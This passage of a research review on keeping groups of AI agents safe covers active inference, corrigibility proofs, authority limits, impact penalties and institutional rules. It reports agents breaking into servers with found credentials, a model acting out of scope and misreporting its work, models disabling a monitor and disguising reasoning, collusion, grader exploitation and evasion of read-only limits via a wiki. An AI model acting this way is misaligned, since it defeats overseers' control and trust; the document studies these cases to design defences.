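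In the formal version, each agent's model covers the actions of every agent in the group and how the environment will respond. These models may disagree, so Albarracin and colleagues use a sheaf, a mathematical structure for joining local pieces of information that have to match wherever they overlap. Suppose the first robot expects to search the cellar while the second searches the kitchen, but the second expects both of them to search the cellar. Both models cover the second robot's next move but disagree about it, so they can't be joined. If the models fit together, the group can share protentions. The same mathematics might help agents find a disagreement and resolve it by communicating, but Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a specific model to test.

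*Interactive inference* (2022) simulates simpler cases, in which a leader and a follower perform a joint task. The leader's model includes beliefs about the goal they share, so the leader favours actions that reduce the follower's uncertainty about that goal, without any separate reward for being helpful.

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, tested what such abilities do for a group. Two agents moved around a ring of 60 cells, using a chemical signal to work out where they were. One sensed the signal well and the other hardly at all. They shared one target, and each also had a private one. In some versions, the weak agent had "theory of mind", which let it infer its own position from its partner's movements. In some, "goal alignment" made both agents drop their private targets. Kaufmann et al. ran each combination 180 times.

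With theory of mind alone, the weak agent settled on a target sooner, but the joint score didn't improve because each agent still went for its private target about half the time. With goal alignment alone, the joint score improved, but the weak agent did worse than with theory of mind alone. The pair did best with both abilities. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that too much attention to a partner can lead to "the blind leading the blind".

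They chose the shared target and told the agents which one it was, though they present this as collective intelligence that arises without incentives imposed from outside. The joint score measured how well the agents reached that target, so making them drop their other targets was very likely to raise it. The experiment shows that watching a better-informed partner can help, but not how a group would come to have a goal. It also doesn't define how the group as a whole would act on its surroundings.

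A group could in principle have a generative model of its own, with preferences that differ from its members'. *As One and Many* presents a method for recovering such a model and reports no earlier work that had done so. If the method is reliable, investigators could use it to look for a collective goal, in addition to changing the group's circumstances and watching what it does.

### The safety case

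Supporters of active inference think it would make AI systems easier to inspect and correct. A designer can read the robot's preference for seeing the keys and change it from 0.9 to 0.6. The decision rule always minimises expected free energy, so Wilson and colleagues argue that any odd behaviour must come from a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a bad modelling assumption, all of which an engineer can look for. For example, if the robot kept avoiding the cellar after someone installed a lamp there, the engineer could find the outdated figure for how well it sees in the dark.

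Friston and colleagues add that an agent needn't maximise one number at the expense of everything else. It can have firm preferences, such as not being eaten, alongside mild ones, such as coffee over tea. They also think an intelligent system should be curious about people and ask them questions unprompted. This curiosity could lead subagents to ask the questions that Tomašev and colleagues want from them, provided each subagent's model included some uncertainty about what its principal wanted.

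But curiosity can also be unsafe, because the information-gain term doesn't depend on whether anyone has authorised the agent to look. The Hugging Face attackers, who mostly seem to have wanted information about the scorer, weren't active-inference agents. For an active-inference agent, though, the same break-in would score well on information gain, and only a strong enough preference against it would keep the agent out.

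### Putting a language model in the loop

Most active-inference agents store their models as tables of numbers. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025), who works at IBM, proposes storing them as sentences that a language model would read and revise. The sentences would describe what an agent should expect to observe in a given situation, what its actions change, what it prefers and what it assumes at the start. His reason, which other supporters of active inference might find awkward, is that in complex settings preferences written as numbers are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network.

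The agents would form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Preferences would pass down from each level to the next, and reports of surprising observations would pass up. An agent could carry out a plan itself, give the work to an agent it had used before, or advertise for a new one.

The language model would also check its reasoning by judging each plan in two ways. Expected free energy can be split into risk, which is how far the likely observations are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity, which is how poorly observations reveal what caused them. In the search for the keys, the kitchen has a risk of 1.033 and no ambiguity. The cellar has a risk of 0.886 and an ambiguity of 0.485, which add up to 1.371, the same *G* as before. Wen wants the model to make both comparisons in words and keep going until they agree. Numerical results are mathematically guaranteed to agree, but verbal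 comparisons may agree only because the model has made the same mistake twice.

Wen tested none of this. He calls the work conceptual and proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, that would measure whether agents respond to correction in the middle of a task and whether their preferences drift. He also lists four ways the scheme could fail:

- Reasoning in words may take too much computing and be hard to debug.
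- The sentences may not reveal what the language model is really doing.
- Competition between agents may favour dangerous strategies.
- The hierarchy may become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows.

The proposal's account of correction is its least convincing part. Wen argues that agents that try to avoid surprise will be responsive to corrective feedback. But being switched off would surprise an agent that expects to finish its search, unless its designer had also given it a preference for accepting shutdown. Wen himself predicts that agents may act to preserve themselves and wants researchers to watch for survival strategies among agents due for replacement. When the system gets stuck, a high-level agent may also create new agents with different preferences. Fixed safety instructions in the agents' prompts are supposed to keep these within bounds.

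### Objections and replies

Someone still has to specify the preferences. According to *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), they can be understood as rewards in another form, with the preferred probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. Preferring the keys by 0.9 to 0.1 is therefore equivalent to a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, for seeing them. Choosing the number is hard even though it is readable. The robot would still start in the kitchen at a preferred probability of 0.999 but in the cellar at 0.9999, and few people could say in advance which they wanted.

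The robot could also satisfy its preference in the wrong way. If its goal is for its camera to show the keys, a photograph of them might be enough. A designer can instead attach the preference to the hidden state of having found the keys, but the robot will still act on its own belief about whether it has found them. In response to the comparison with rewards, Friston and colleagues argue that reward-seeking is only a special case, in which an agent has one precise preference and is nearly indifferent to everything else. That is a fair point about flexibility, but more preferences also mean more numbers to get right. Friston and colleagues accept that questions of power and bias need laws and social norms as well as engineering.

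A language model inside the loop raises a different problem, because the model may not follow a written preference. The shop owner's "be careful with people who have complained" was an explicit preference, and her orchestrator still misread it. Wen warns that models trained on written principles may learn to sound safe without behaving safely. He thinks the mathematics of active inference offers stronger guarantees, but these apply only if the model actually ranks its plans by expected free energy.

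One way to make the preference affect which plan is chosen is to have the language model suggest plans and estimate probabilities, and have ordinary code calculate the scores and choose the plan. *Know You Before You Speak* goes some way in this direction by scoring possible moves in a conversation on how much they would reveal about the user and how well they would lead to preferred outcomes. Under this arrangement, the language model would still supply the estimates and could skew them to favor a particular plan.

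Critics also doubt that the free-energy principle, the general claim on which active inference rests, has any empirical content. Under its broad form, anything that persists can be described as if it were minimising free energy. Friston and colleagues extend this to rocks, whose interiors carry information about the temperature outside. A description that fits everything can't be proved wrong, which is also the weakness of the definition of agency under which a brick was perfectly rational. Albarracin and colleagues reply that active inference is a framework for building models and makes no metaphysical claims. Particular models can fail, as a model of the robot would if it predicted that the robot would go to the kitchen and the robot went to the cellar. But this reply also means that the principle provides no evidence that any given agent is safe, so each design needs its own evidence.

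Most of the designs so far are for narrow jobs. *EcoNet* (2025) uses several active-inference agents to manage household energy, and *BRAIN* (2026) uses the theory to divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Curiosity is useful in *BRAIN* because an agent may give a service extra capacity partly to find out whether the service's performance improves. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) tries to explain how engineers should build the individual members of Friston's ecosystem, a question the original proposal left open.

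In a table, Friston and colleagues rated the readiness of each stage of their programme. For shared intelligence, they called the theory "established", citing four works, including Kaufmann's simulation of two agents on a ring. They called the proof of principle "aspirational" and allowed eight years for it.

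## Limiting which goals agents may generate

Designers can write a group's objective as a reward, an instruction or a set of preferences. In each case, the agents must work out how to achieve it, and in doing so they generate goals that nobody assigned. Most of these are harmless, such as opening an account to buy a ticket. To guard against the rest, designers can check goals before agents adopt them, limit agents' authority, build agents that give up a goal when told to, or penalise side effects.

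### Checking goals in advance

The most direct way to limit agents' goals is to pair a generator, which proposes goals, with a checker, which admits only those in a permitted set. The generator might be a language model that writes its next subgoal, or an autotelic agent that invents goals to practise. The checker should be separate software that the agent can't edit.

A designer can define the permitted goals with a goal language, a small vocabulary that agents must use to state their goals. For a booking agent, every goal might have to begin with "find", "compare" or "buy", followed by a kind of ticket, a route, a date and a maximum price. "Buy a train ticket to Lyon for Friday, at most €150" fits this form. The checker rejects "Take over another customer's account" because it doesn't fit, even if the designer never thought of it. But the checker also rejects "arrange a video call", so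 the agent can't pursue that alternative when a strike stops the trains.

An agent can ask a person about goals that its designers didn't foresee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Nayebi, includes this option among the agent's actions. Before taking action *a*, the agent can choose *w*(*a*) and wait for a human to approve *a* or switch the agent off. This works well for one agent with a few important decisions. But if 100 agents each ask once a minute and each answer takes ten seconds, about 17 people would have to work continuously to answer them all.

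A formal check replaces the person with a program that tries to prove that the agent can't do something forbidden. Nayebi proves that no program can determine this for every agent and every environment. This follows from a classic result in computer science, that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever finish. For example, an agent could run some program and break its own off switch if the program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent would break its switch could also tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

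A checker can get around this by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe, but then it will also reject some safe agents. It can instead look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which Nayebi shows is feasible, but an agent that behaves for 1,000 steps and misbehaves on the next would pass a 1,000-step check.

All these checks have a more basic weakness when they rely on the goal an agent declares, because the agent may pursue a different one. An agent on the ExploitGym message board could truthfully have declared the goal "learn how the scorer works", and a checker might have allowed it as research. Goal drift is also hard to catch by checking declared goals, because the agent never proposes a new one. Comparing an agent's actions with its declared goal helps somewhat. If an agent that says it is comparing train prices starts guessing a stranger's password, the checker can see that something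 is wrong without knowing the agent's real goal.

### Passing on less authority

Limits on what agents can do work even when nobody knows what goals the agents are pursuing. In a group where agents start other agents, the usual rule is that a subagent may receive no more authority than its parent holds, and only for a set time and budget. An orchestrator with £500 to spend by Friday might give a subagent £200 until Wednesday, and that subagent might give £50 to its own subagent until Tuesday. An expiry date would also have stopped the subagent that was still checking train prices three weeks after the meeting.

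When a parent agent gives a subagent a budget, the software that issues the money has to subtract the amount from the parent's budget as well as check that the parent has that much. Otherwise, an orchestrator with £500 could give ten subagents £500 each. None of them would have more than the orchestrator had, but together they could spend £5,000. The software that issues money or passwords therefore has to record what each parent has already given away.

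These limits hold only where that software controls access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials they had found on the internet, so their authority didn't come from any parent. A designer can reduce this risk by blocking connections to all servers except those on an approved list, but a single gap in the block may be enough to let agents through.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI need not take the form of agents with open-ended goals, because a collection of services could do the same jobs, each delivering a limited result with limited time and resources. His main example is machine translation, where a system may know a great deal about the world but its task is finished once it has translated the sentence.

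Drexler addresses a common worry about AI, that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal. He argues that these subgoals bring benefits only later. A system whose task ends in a minute would waste time and computing by pursuing them, so training that rewards efficiency should remove them. He grants that companies and other organisations that use AI services may still pursue such goals.

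A narrow task can still lead to a huge subgoal. Drexler himself recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine could serve the goal of playing the best possible chess by turning everything within reach into chess computers. In ExploitGym, a milder case, each task ended with a single flag, but impossible problems and large computing budgets left hundreds of agents with days to spend on other routes. Limiting the result did little good when the agents had so much time and so many resources.

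Drexler also warns that services that depend on one another could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more study of when this happens. He thinks designers can prevent AI systems from secretly cooperating by using many systems with different histories, knowledge and aims, and by giving them little chance to observe one another. A swarm of copies that share a message board meets few of these conditions.

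### An agent that didn't stay in scope

Any limit on authority works better if agents also respect it without being forced to. In September 2026, OpenAI found that its next model didn't reliably respect such limits. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI dropped the model partly because it would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization". The other reason was that the model did worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. The two faults are worse together because a checker that relies on an agent's own reports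 may never learn that the agent went out of scope.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model in scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. OpenAI hasn't shown that the improvement caused the scope problem, but the two are plausibly connected, because a model that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another one.

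### Goals that accept change

If an agent adopts a bad goal, people need to be able to change it. Researchers usually judge designs meant to allow this by five criteria that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent should shut down when told to, not prevent people from giving the order, not provoke them into giving it, build only agents that also obey shutdown orders, and otherwise do its job.

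*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows why the second and third criteria conflict. A simulated agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People will eventually press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent obeys the button, but whenever it has any influence over politics, it diverts some production into lobbying people to delay pressing it.

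If the reward for electric cars after the press is raised to 1.5 points, the agent still lobbies for delay. At exactly 2 it stops lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbies for people to press the button sooner. A designer would have to find the exact balancing reward in advance for every possible correction. Holtman's solution adds a layer to the agent's reward function that calculates that reward when the button is pressed.

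Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route, which starts by letting the agent refuse. Imagine an agent on a grid that gets 32 points for reaching a target, and the points lose 5% of their value with every move. The direct route takes 10 moves but crosses a tile that has a 90% chance of sending a shutdown order. A detour of 14 moves passes a button that disables the tile. The agent then has four options:

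| Option | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designer simply bans refusal, the agent takes a detour to disable the tile, because that option scores best, at 15.6 against 1.9. The transformation gives each route the value it would have if the agent refused, whether or not it does, and adds a bonus for accepting shutdown, here 8 points. Refusing carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to take the detour, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The agent therefore takes the direct route and shuts down if told to.

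The agent also receives this value when it chooses an action, before it sees the result, and it cares about no later reward. Its choice still takes the future into account, because the value predicts how well the original goal would be met. But the agent gains nothing by surviving to collect more reward or by tampering with its goal after choosing.

Hudson proves that this works for almost any goal, and that the agent performs as well as before until somebody requests a change. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that an action has the same effects whichever of the two goals the agent has. Corrections must arrive through designated channels, and blocking those channels must leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

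In a test on a grid like this one, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two relevant settings, which is about the maximum because the tile sent an order only 90% of the time. Agents trained in four other ways accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. Those that couldn't refuse disabled the tile in 62 to 80% of runs, as expected from the reasoning above. In a second test, where agents picked fruit, a large reward for accepting corrections worked nearly as well as the transformation.

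Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that passed tests, but they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if their goal was just to pass, and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none.

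The models still cheated in 92% of cases. This is expected, because the transformation makes a bad goal correctable without improving it. The experiment shows only that models mostly followed an instruction to accept shutdown. A model trained to pursue a goal persistently might not follow it.

### Five ranked values

Nayebi proposes giving the agent several separate values, which the paper calls utility heads, and ranking them:

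1. **Deference:** wait for a human's approval.
2. **Switch access:** keep the off switch working.
3. **Truthfulness:** say only what is true.
4. **Caution:** avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones.
5. **Usefulness:** do the task.

The agent adds up its weighted scores on all five, but the weights are far enough apart that doing the task well can't make up for breaking a safety rule. Weights of 40, 30, 25, 21 and 1 would meet Nayebi's conditions if usefulness ran from −1 to 1 and every side effect that counted carried at least a tenth of the maximum penalty. Acting without approval instead of waiting lowers the agent's deference score from +1 to −1, which loses 80 points. It can't gain on switch access, because acting without approval in this game means disabling the switch. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and usefulness is 50 + 21 + 2 = 73 points.

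Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for the human's decision, keeps the switch working and tells the truth in a one-round off-switch game, even if neither the agent nor the human can see everything. The result also benefits people only if the human switches the agent off whenever its action looks harmful on balance, and if being switched off is not itself harmful on average. If the human approves everything, the agent is still corrigible but it is not safe.

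A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that start other agents, which inherit the same five values. It allows for small errors in learning the values and in planning. But its conditions imply that the agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. Every safety margin must exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one round later, and *B* is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible value of the task. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and *B* is more than four times that weight, so γ has to be below 1/9.

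The theorem's upper limit on the chance of a violation also multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that grows every round. When γ is 1/9, the factor exceeds 400 million by the tenth round. The true risk may be much lower, but the theorem guarantees little over many rounds unless the errors are almost zero. Nayebi doesn't claim to have a finished solution for current language models.

Hudson and Nayebi both secure obedience by making the agent short-sighted about its own rewards. Both also try to cover groups of agents by controlling what each agent creates. Hudson's extended version penalises any action that would create an agent that resists correction, but it assumes that designers already have a list of those actions. Controls on creation also don't cover an agent that recruits an existing agent by leaving it a message, which is how the Hugging Face attack grew.

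The transformation leaves another gap in groups. It removes an agent's reason to resist changes to itself and, in the extended version, to agents descended from it. But an agent does worse when people shut down an unrelated agent it depends on, so it may still have a reason to protect that agent. Designers would have to extend the transformation to the whole group, so that each agent valued its actions as if it could refuse a shutdown on behalf of any member.

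### Penalising side effects

An agent that accepts every correction can still do damage before anyone thinks of correcting it, and a designer cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. Impact penalties are meant to address this problem by reducing an agent's reward when it changes what people could do afterwards, whether or not anyone foresaw the change.

Nayebi's caution head adapts a method called attainable utility preservation, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. The designer picks *k* auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each one, the agent compares how well it expects the goal to be met after its action with how well it expects the goal to be met if it does nothing on this step:

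penalty = (1/*k*) Σᵢ |E[*u*ᵢ after doing nothing] − E[*u*ᵢ after acting]|

The subagent that deleted 212 customers from the shop's database could have had four auxiliary goals: being able to contact every customer, restore any record, send a mailing, and switch the agent off. Deleting the records reduces its ability to achieve the first two from 1 to 0 and doesn't affect the other two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Making a separate mailing list has a penalty of 0. The penalty would have led the subagent to leave the records in place, even if it hadn't learned what the owner meant by "be careful".

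How well the method works depends on the auxiliary goals. If none of them involved customer records, there would be no penalty for deleting the records, and if only two of 100 goals involved them, the penalty would be only 0.02. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. For an agent steering a car, doing nothing may mean leaving the road, so the penalty would count keeping the car on the road as a large effect. Some tasks, such as replacing a company's payment system, consist almost entirely of large effects. Nayebi's evidence for the caution head is mathematical, so it is unknown how well a language model would estimate such penalties in a real company.

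### When every agent keeps to its limit

All these limits can fail for a group even if each agent obeys them. For example, if a server fails at 2,000 requests a minute and 100 agents are each allowed 50 requests a minute, the group can bring the server down by sending 5,000 requests a minute without any agent exceeding its limit. Someone checking any one agent's log would find nothing wrong.

What the server needs is a limit on the sum:

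*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₀₀ < 2,000

where *r*ᵢ is the number of requests agent *i* sends in a minute. The simplest way to guarantee this is to give each agent a fixed share, say 19 requests, for a total of 1,900. But if only ten agents have work to do, they can then send just 190 requests between them, and the server sits mostly idle. Fixed shares also fail if an agent can start subagents that each get a new share of 19.

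A joint budget avoids both problems. The group has one pool of 1,900 permits a minute, and each request from any agent uses one. Ten busy agents can use 190 each, and starting more subagents adds no permits. The software has to check the pool and remove a permit in a single step. Otherwise, 100 agents could simultaneously find the last permit available and all use it. If other groups use the same server, all the groups have to share one pool, or two groups that each keep to 1,900 will still overload the server.

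Joint budgets suit anything that can be added up across agents, including money, computing time and messages to customers. They could also cover side effects. If designers ignore any penalty below 0.02 so that agents can do their work, 100 agents that each cause a separate loss of 0.01 will incur no penalty, even though their losses total 1.

Some harms don't add up in this way. Suppose three agents are clearing out duplicates of a file that has three copies. If each deletes a different copy, expecting the other two to remain, the file is lost. Permissions can also combine. If an agent that can read customers' complaints shares a message board with one that can publish, the group can publish the complaints, even though neither agent could do so alone. A limit on a total isn't enough in these cases. There must also be rules about what the group must preserve, such as at least one copy of every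 file, or which permissions must never be combined, and a way to track what all the agents are doing.

A shared pool also doesn't determine which agents get the permits. Requests at 30 a second, the highest rate in Anthropic's experiment with a job system, would use up 1,800 of the 1,900 permits each minute, so one agent's trivial task could take permits that another agent needs for an urgent one.

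### What the limits cost

A group of agents that could adopt no new subgoals would be safe in one respect but nearly useless. Nobody could have listed in advance the subgoals that OpenAI's agents needed for the Navier–Stokes proof, since finding them was most of the work. Checking each new subgoal can also interrupt long tasks, even if the checker is fairly accurate. If a job needs 20 unforeseen but harmless subgoals and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of such subgoals, the job has only a 36% chance of running without interruption. People under pressure to finish may then switch the checker off.

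Strict limits are therefore easiest to justify where a mistake would be large or hard to undo. An agent could be free to adopt subgoals that need no new authority, fit within the joint budget and have reversible effects. It would need approval for a subgoal that required new credentials, somebody else's computer or a permanent deletion. The booking agent could then look up trains, hotels and video calls freely, but would have to ask before spending the money. The ExploitGym agents could have tried any idea on the program they were working on, but would have needed a person's permission to access Hugging Face's servers.

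This division still requires judgement about what counts as reversible, and it works only if software outside the agents enforces it. But it would need far fewer approvals than Nayebi's agent, which waits before every action, and it doesn't depend on agents declaring their goals honestly.

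## Rules and institutions among agents

A joint budget for a group of agents is a simple example of an institution, a set of rules, roles and sanctions that governs how agents' actions combine into collective outcomes. A football league is a fuller example, with referees and a ban for any player who gets a red card. Several researchers now argue that people who deploy many AI agents should design the group's rules as carefully as they train its members. One reason is that many current ways of monitoring and testing single agents won't simply extend to groups, as Anderson points out.

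There is some direct evidence that a small rule can change what the same agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests, so an honest agent had to fail or report the fault. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would label a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group with the same model and the same ban on cheating, 4 of 68 cheated. The agents in that group had teammates and an empty record of their work, and they were not told about the "accepted" label.

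### A patchwork of lesser agents

Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that it may first appear across many less capable agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

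In one example, a group of agents writes a report on a company's finances that none of them could write alone. One agent splits up the job, a second finds news and official filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to look for trends. Businesses might assemble such groups without intending to build AGI, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model costs too much for most jobs. Once agents can easily find and hire one another, a better orchestrator could suddenly combine their existing skills. The group might even include people, if agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow tasks.

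It could be hard to tell when this had happened, because an economy of agents has no release before which a company could test it, as it can with a single model. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay connected and interact often.

The evidence for the hypothesis is thin so far, since controlled comparisons have found little that a team can do but a strong single agent can't. A single system may well get there first. Tomašev and colleagues think their safeguards would be useful even then, because several such systems would have to interact.

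### Four layers of defence

The first layer is the design of the market in which agents trade services. The market would run in a sandbox, a closed environment where people define and watch every connection to the outside world. To enter, an agent would need a cryptographic identity linked to its legal owner. Before taking a risky job, it would deposit a stake, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, since the clutter makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. If transactions surged, circuit breakers would slow or stop the market.

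The next layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting manipulation and stopping on command. If an agent has delegated work, stopping it properly requires a record of every task it has passed on. In another layer, software and independent people monitor the agents. The last layer is law and insurance. A court might hold a collective liable as it would a firm, and an insurer might charge more for a riskier agent.

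The four layers of safeguards protect much better if they don't all fail in the same cases. Tomašev and colleagues require the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated, which may be hard to achieve because reputations, circuit breakers, monitoring and liability would all depend on the same activity logs. Cryptography can reveal that someone has changed an old entry, but an entry that was false from the start could cause safeguards in three of the four layers to fail.

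Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer a less careful one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more. They acknowledge that the market is valuable only if it affects the real world, and that each connection to it is a possible way out. Many of the measures don't yet exist in finished form.

### A graph of permitted states

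Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on this proposal in *Institutional AI*. They doubt that training alone can keep agents aligned once they interact, and want to design the agents' environment so that complying is their best option. Their main tool is a governance graph, which specifies the states an agent can be in, what moves it from one to another, and what it loses by being in each.

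The same group built such a graph for a simulated market in a companion paper with the same short title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). A firm starts as "active". If it seems to be colluding, it moves to "warning", then "fined", and finally "suspended". It can also work its way back, because two rounds of better behaviour earn a credit that reduces its fine.

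Two programs apply the graph. A detector compares public market figures with fixed limits and opens a case when a firm exceeds them. It uses no language model, so a firm can't persuade it. A controller then makes the move the graph prescribes and records it in a permanent log. It can't make moves that aren't in the published graph.

The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. It follows an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, where two firms both made two products and the price of each product was

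*P* = 100 − *Q*/2

*Q* is the total output of that product. Suppose each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper for one firm to make is more expensive for the other. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Buyers pay more when the firms divide the market this way, and the firms can do it without communicating.

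A penalty should deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is what the penalty costs, and Δπ is what collusion earns. Here, Δπ is 356. The graph's lowest fine takes 35% of a round's profit, or 630 from a firm earning 1,800, so it would deter collusion only if the firm expected it at least 56% of the time. The highest fine takes the whole 1,800 and would need a chance of only 20%.

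Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had language-model agents run the firms without being able to message each other. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, and ran 90 trials under each set of rules. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised and dominated a product compared with competing firms.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
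|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Trials scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Trials scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had almost no effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings, but this took 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Only 9 of the 90 trials had none of these.

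The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because the detector and the score both measure specialisation and market share. A firm that learned to stay just within the detector's limits would also get a better score, whatever its customers paid. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines made up part of that fall. Firms under the graph also got a notice every round about their status and how to recover, so the reminders may have helped as well as the penalties. With only two firms, suspending one gives the other a monopoly, which works against the aim of protecting customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that a market of two firms is narrow and that agents might learn to game fixed limits.

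### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

A written ban also failed in a study that Google DeepMind published in September 2026. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures ranging from simple to unsolved. The agents had a public message board, private messages, and a library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. The researchers told the agents in their instructions that cheating would earn no credit, as Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472*, his AI newsletter.

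In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used the flaw to get fraudulent proofs of the other 34 accepted. The cheating spread mostly through the library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Agents that went there to study good proofs found fraudulent ones and copied the method.

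Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw without much hesitation, and another 5 per cent refused at first and then gave in. Two features of the rules seem to have encouraged this. A problem belonged to whoever submitted first, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Cheats also went unpunished, and one agent therefore decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

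Another 24% objected, although nobody had asked them to police the group. Prover-beta audited the library, warned three colleagues in private, and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until someone dealt with the cheating. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw could be exploited but didn't exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Other agents demanded that the organisers cancel the cheating agents' credit and reopen the problems, or proposed repairs to the grader. Even some of the agents that had cheated reported the flaw. The remaining 62% never noticed the cheating.

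None of the protests stopped the cheating. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. Their complaints went to a feedback address that nobody read during the run.

Still, DeepMind's agents did complain, whereas no agent in the Hugging Face attack told a human. Part of the reason may be that DeepMind's agents had an address for complaints, while the few OpenAI agents that considered reporting saw no obvious way to. But the two groups also ran on different models, and OpenAI's agents had come together because they were looking for ways to cheat, so we can't tell from these two cases how much the address mattered.

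### Open channels or silence

DeepMind's researchers advise against stopping agents from communicating. Taking away legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", they write in a passage quoted by The Indian Express. They would instead give agents attractive channels that people can watch, along with penalties that grow with repeated offences.

Clark describes an incident that supports them. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to have read-only access to the web. They found a way to write to an obscure German wiki and left 18,000 posts there, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. The researchers also argue that the same library that spread the cheat let honest agents discover it.

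This argument can be taken too far. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. Cutting it off wouldn't have stopped prover-theta, but without the library, each of the other agents would have had to find the flaw for itself. The audit also came too late to save the remaining problems. The wiki shows that leaky isolation fails, but it is little evidence about isolation that holds.

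DeepMind's case study is good evidence that cheating and resistance can both arise in a group without prompting. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a one-off. The percentages are less reliable, because agents that read the same board and library don't decide independently. Testing whether open channels are better than silence would require comparing groups that differ only in their channels.

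Vaid's experiments come closer to this. In one, agents could see a teammate's cheat, and an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat. 82% of the agents cheated if the system had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Another test used networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating reached 30% when planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. So open discussion helped, but a warning had much less effect after the system had approved the cheat.

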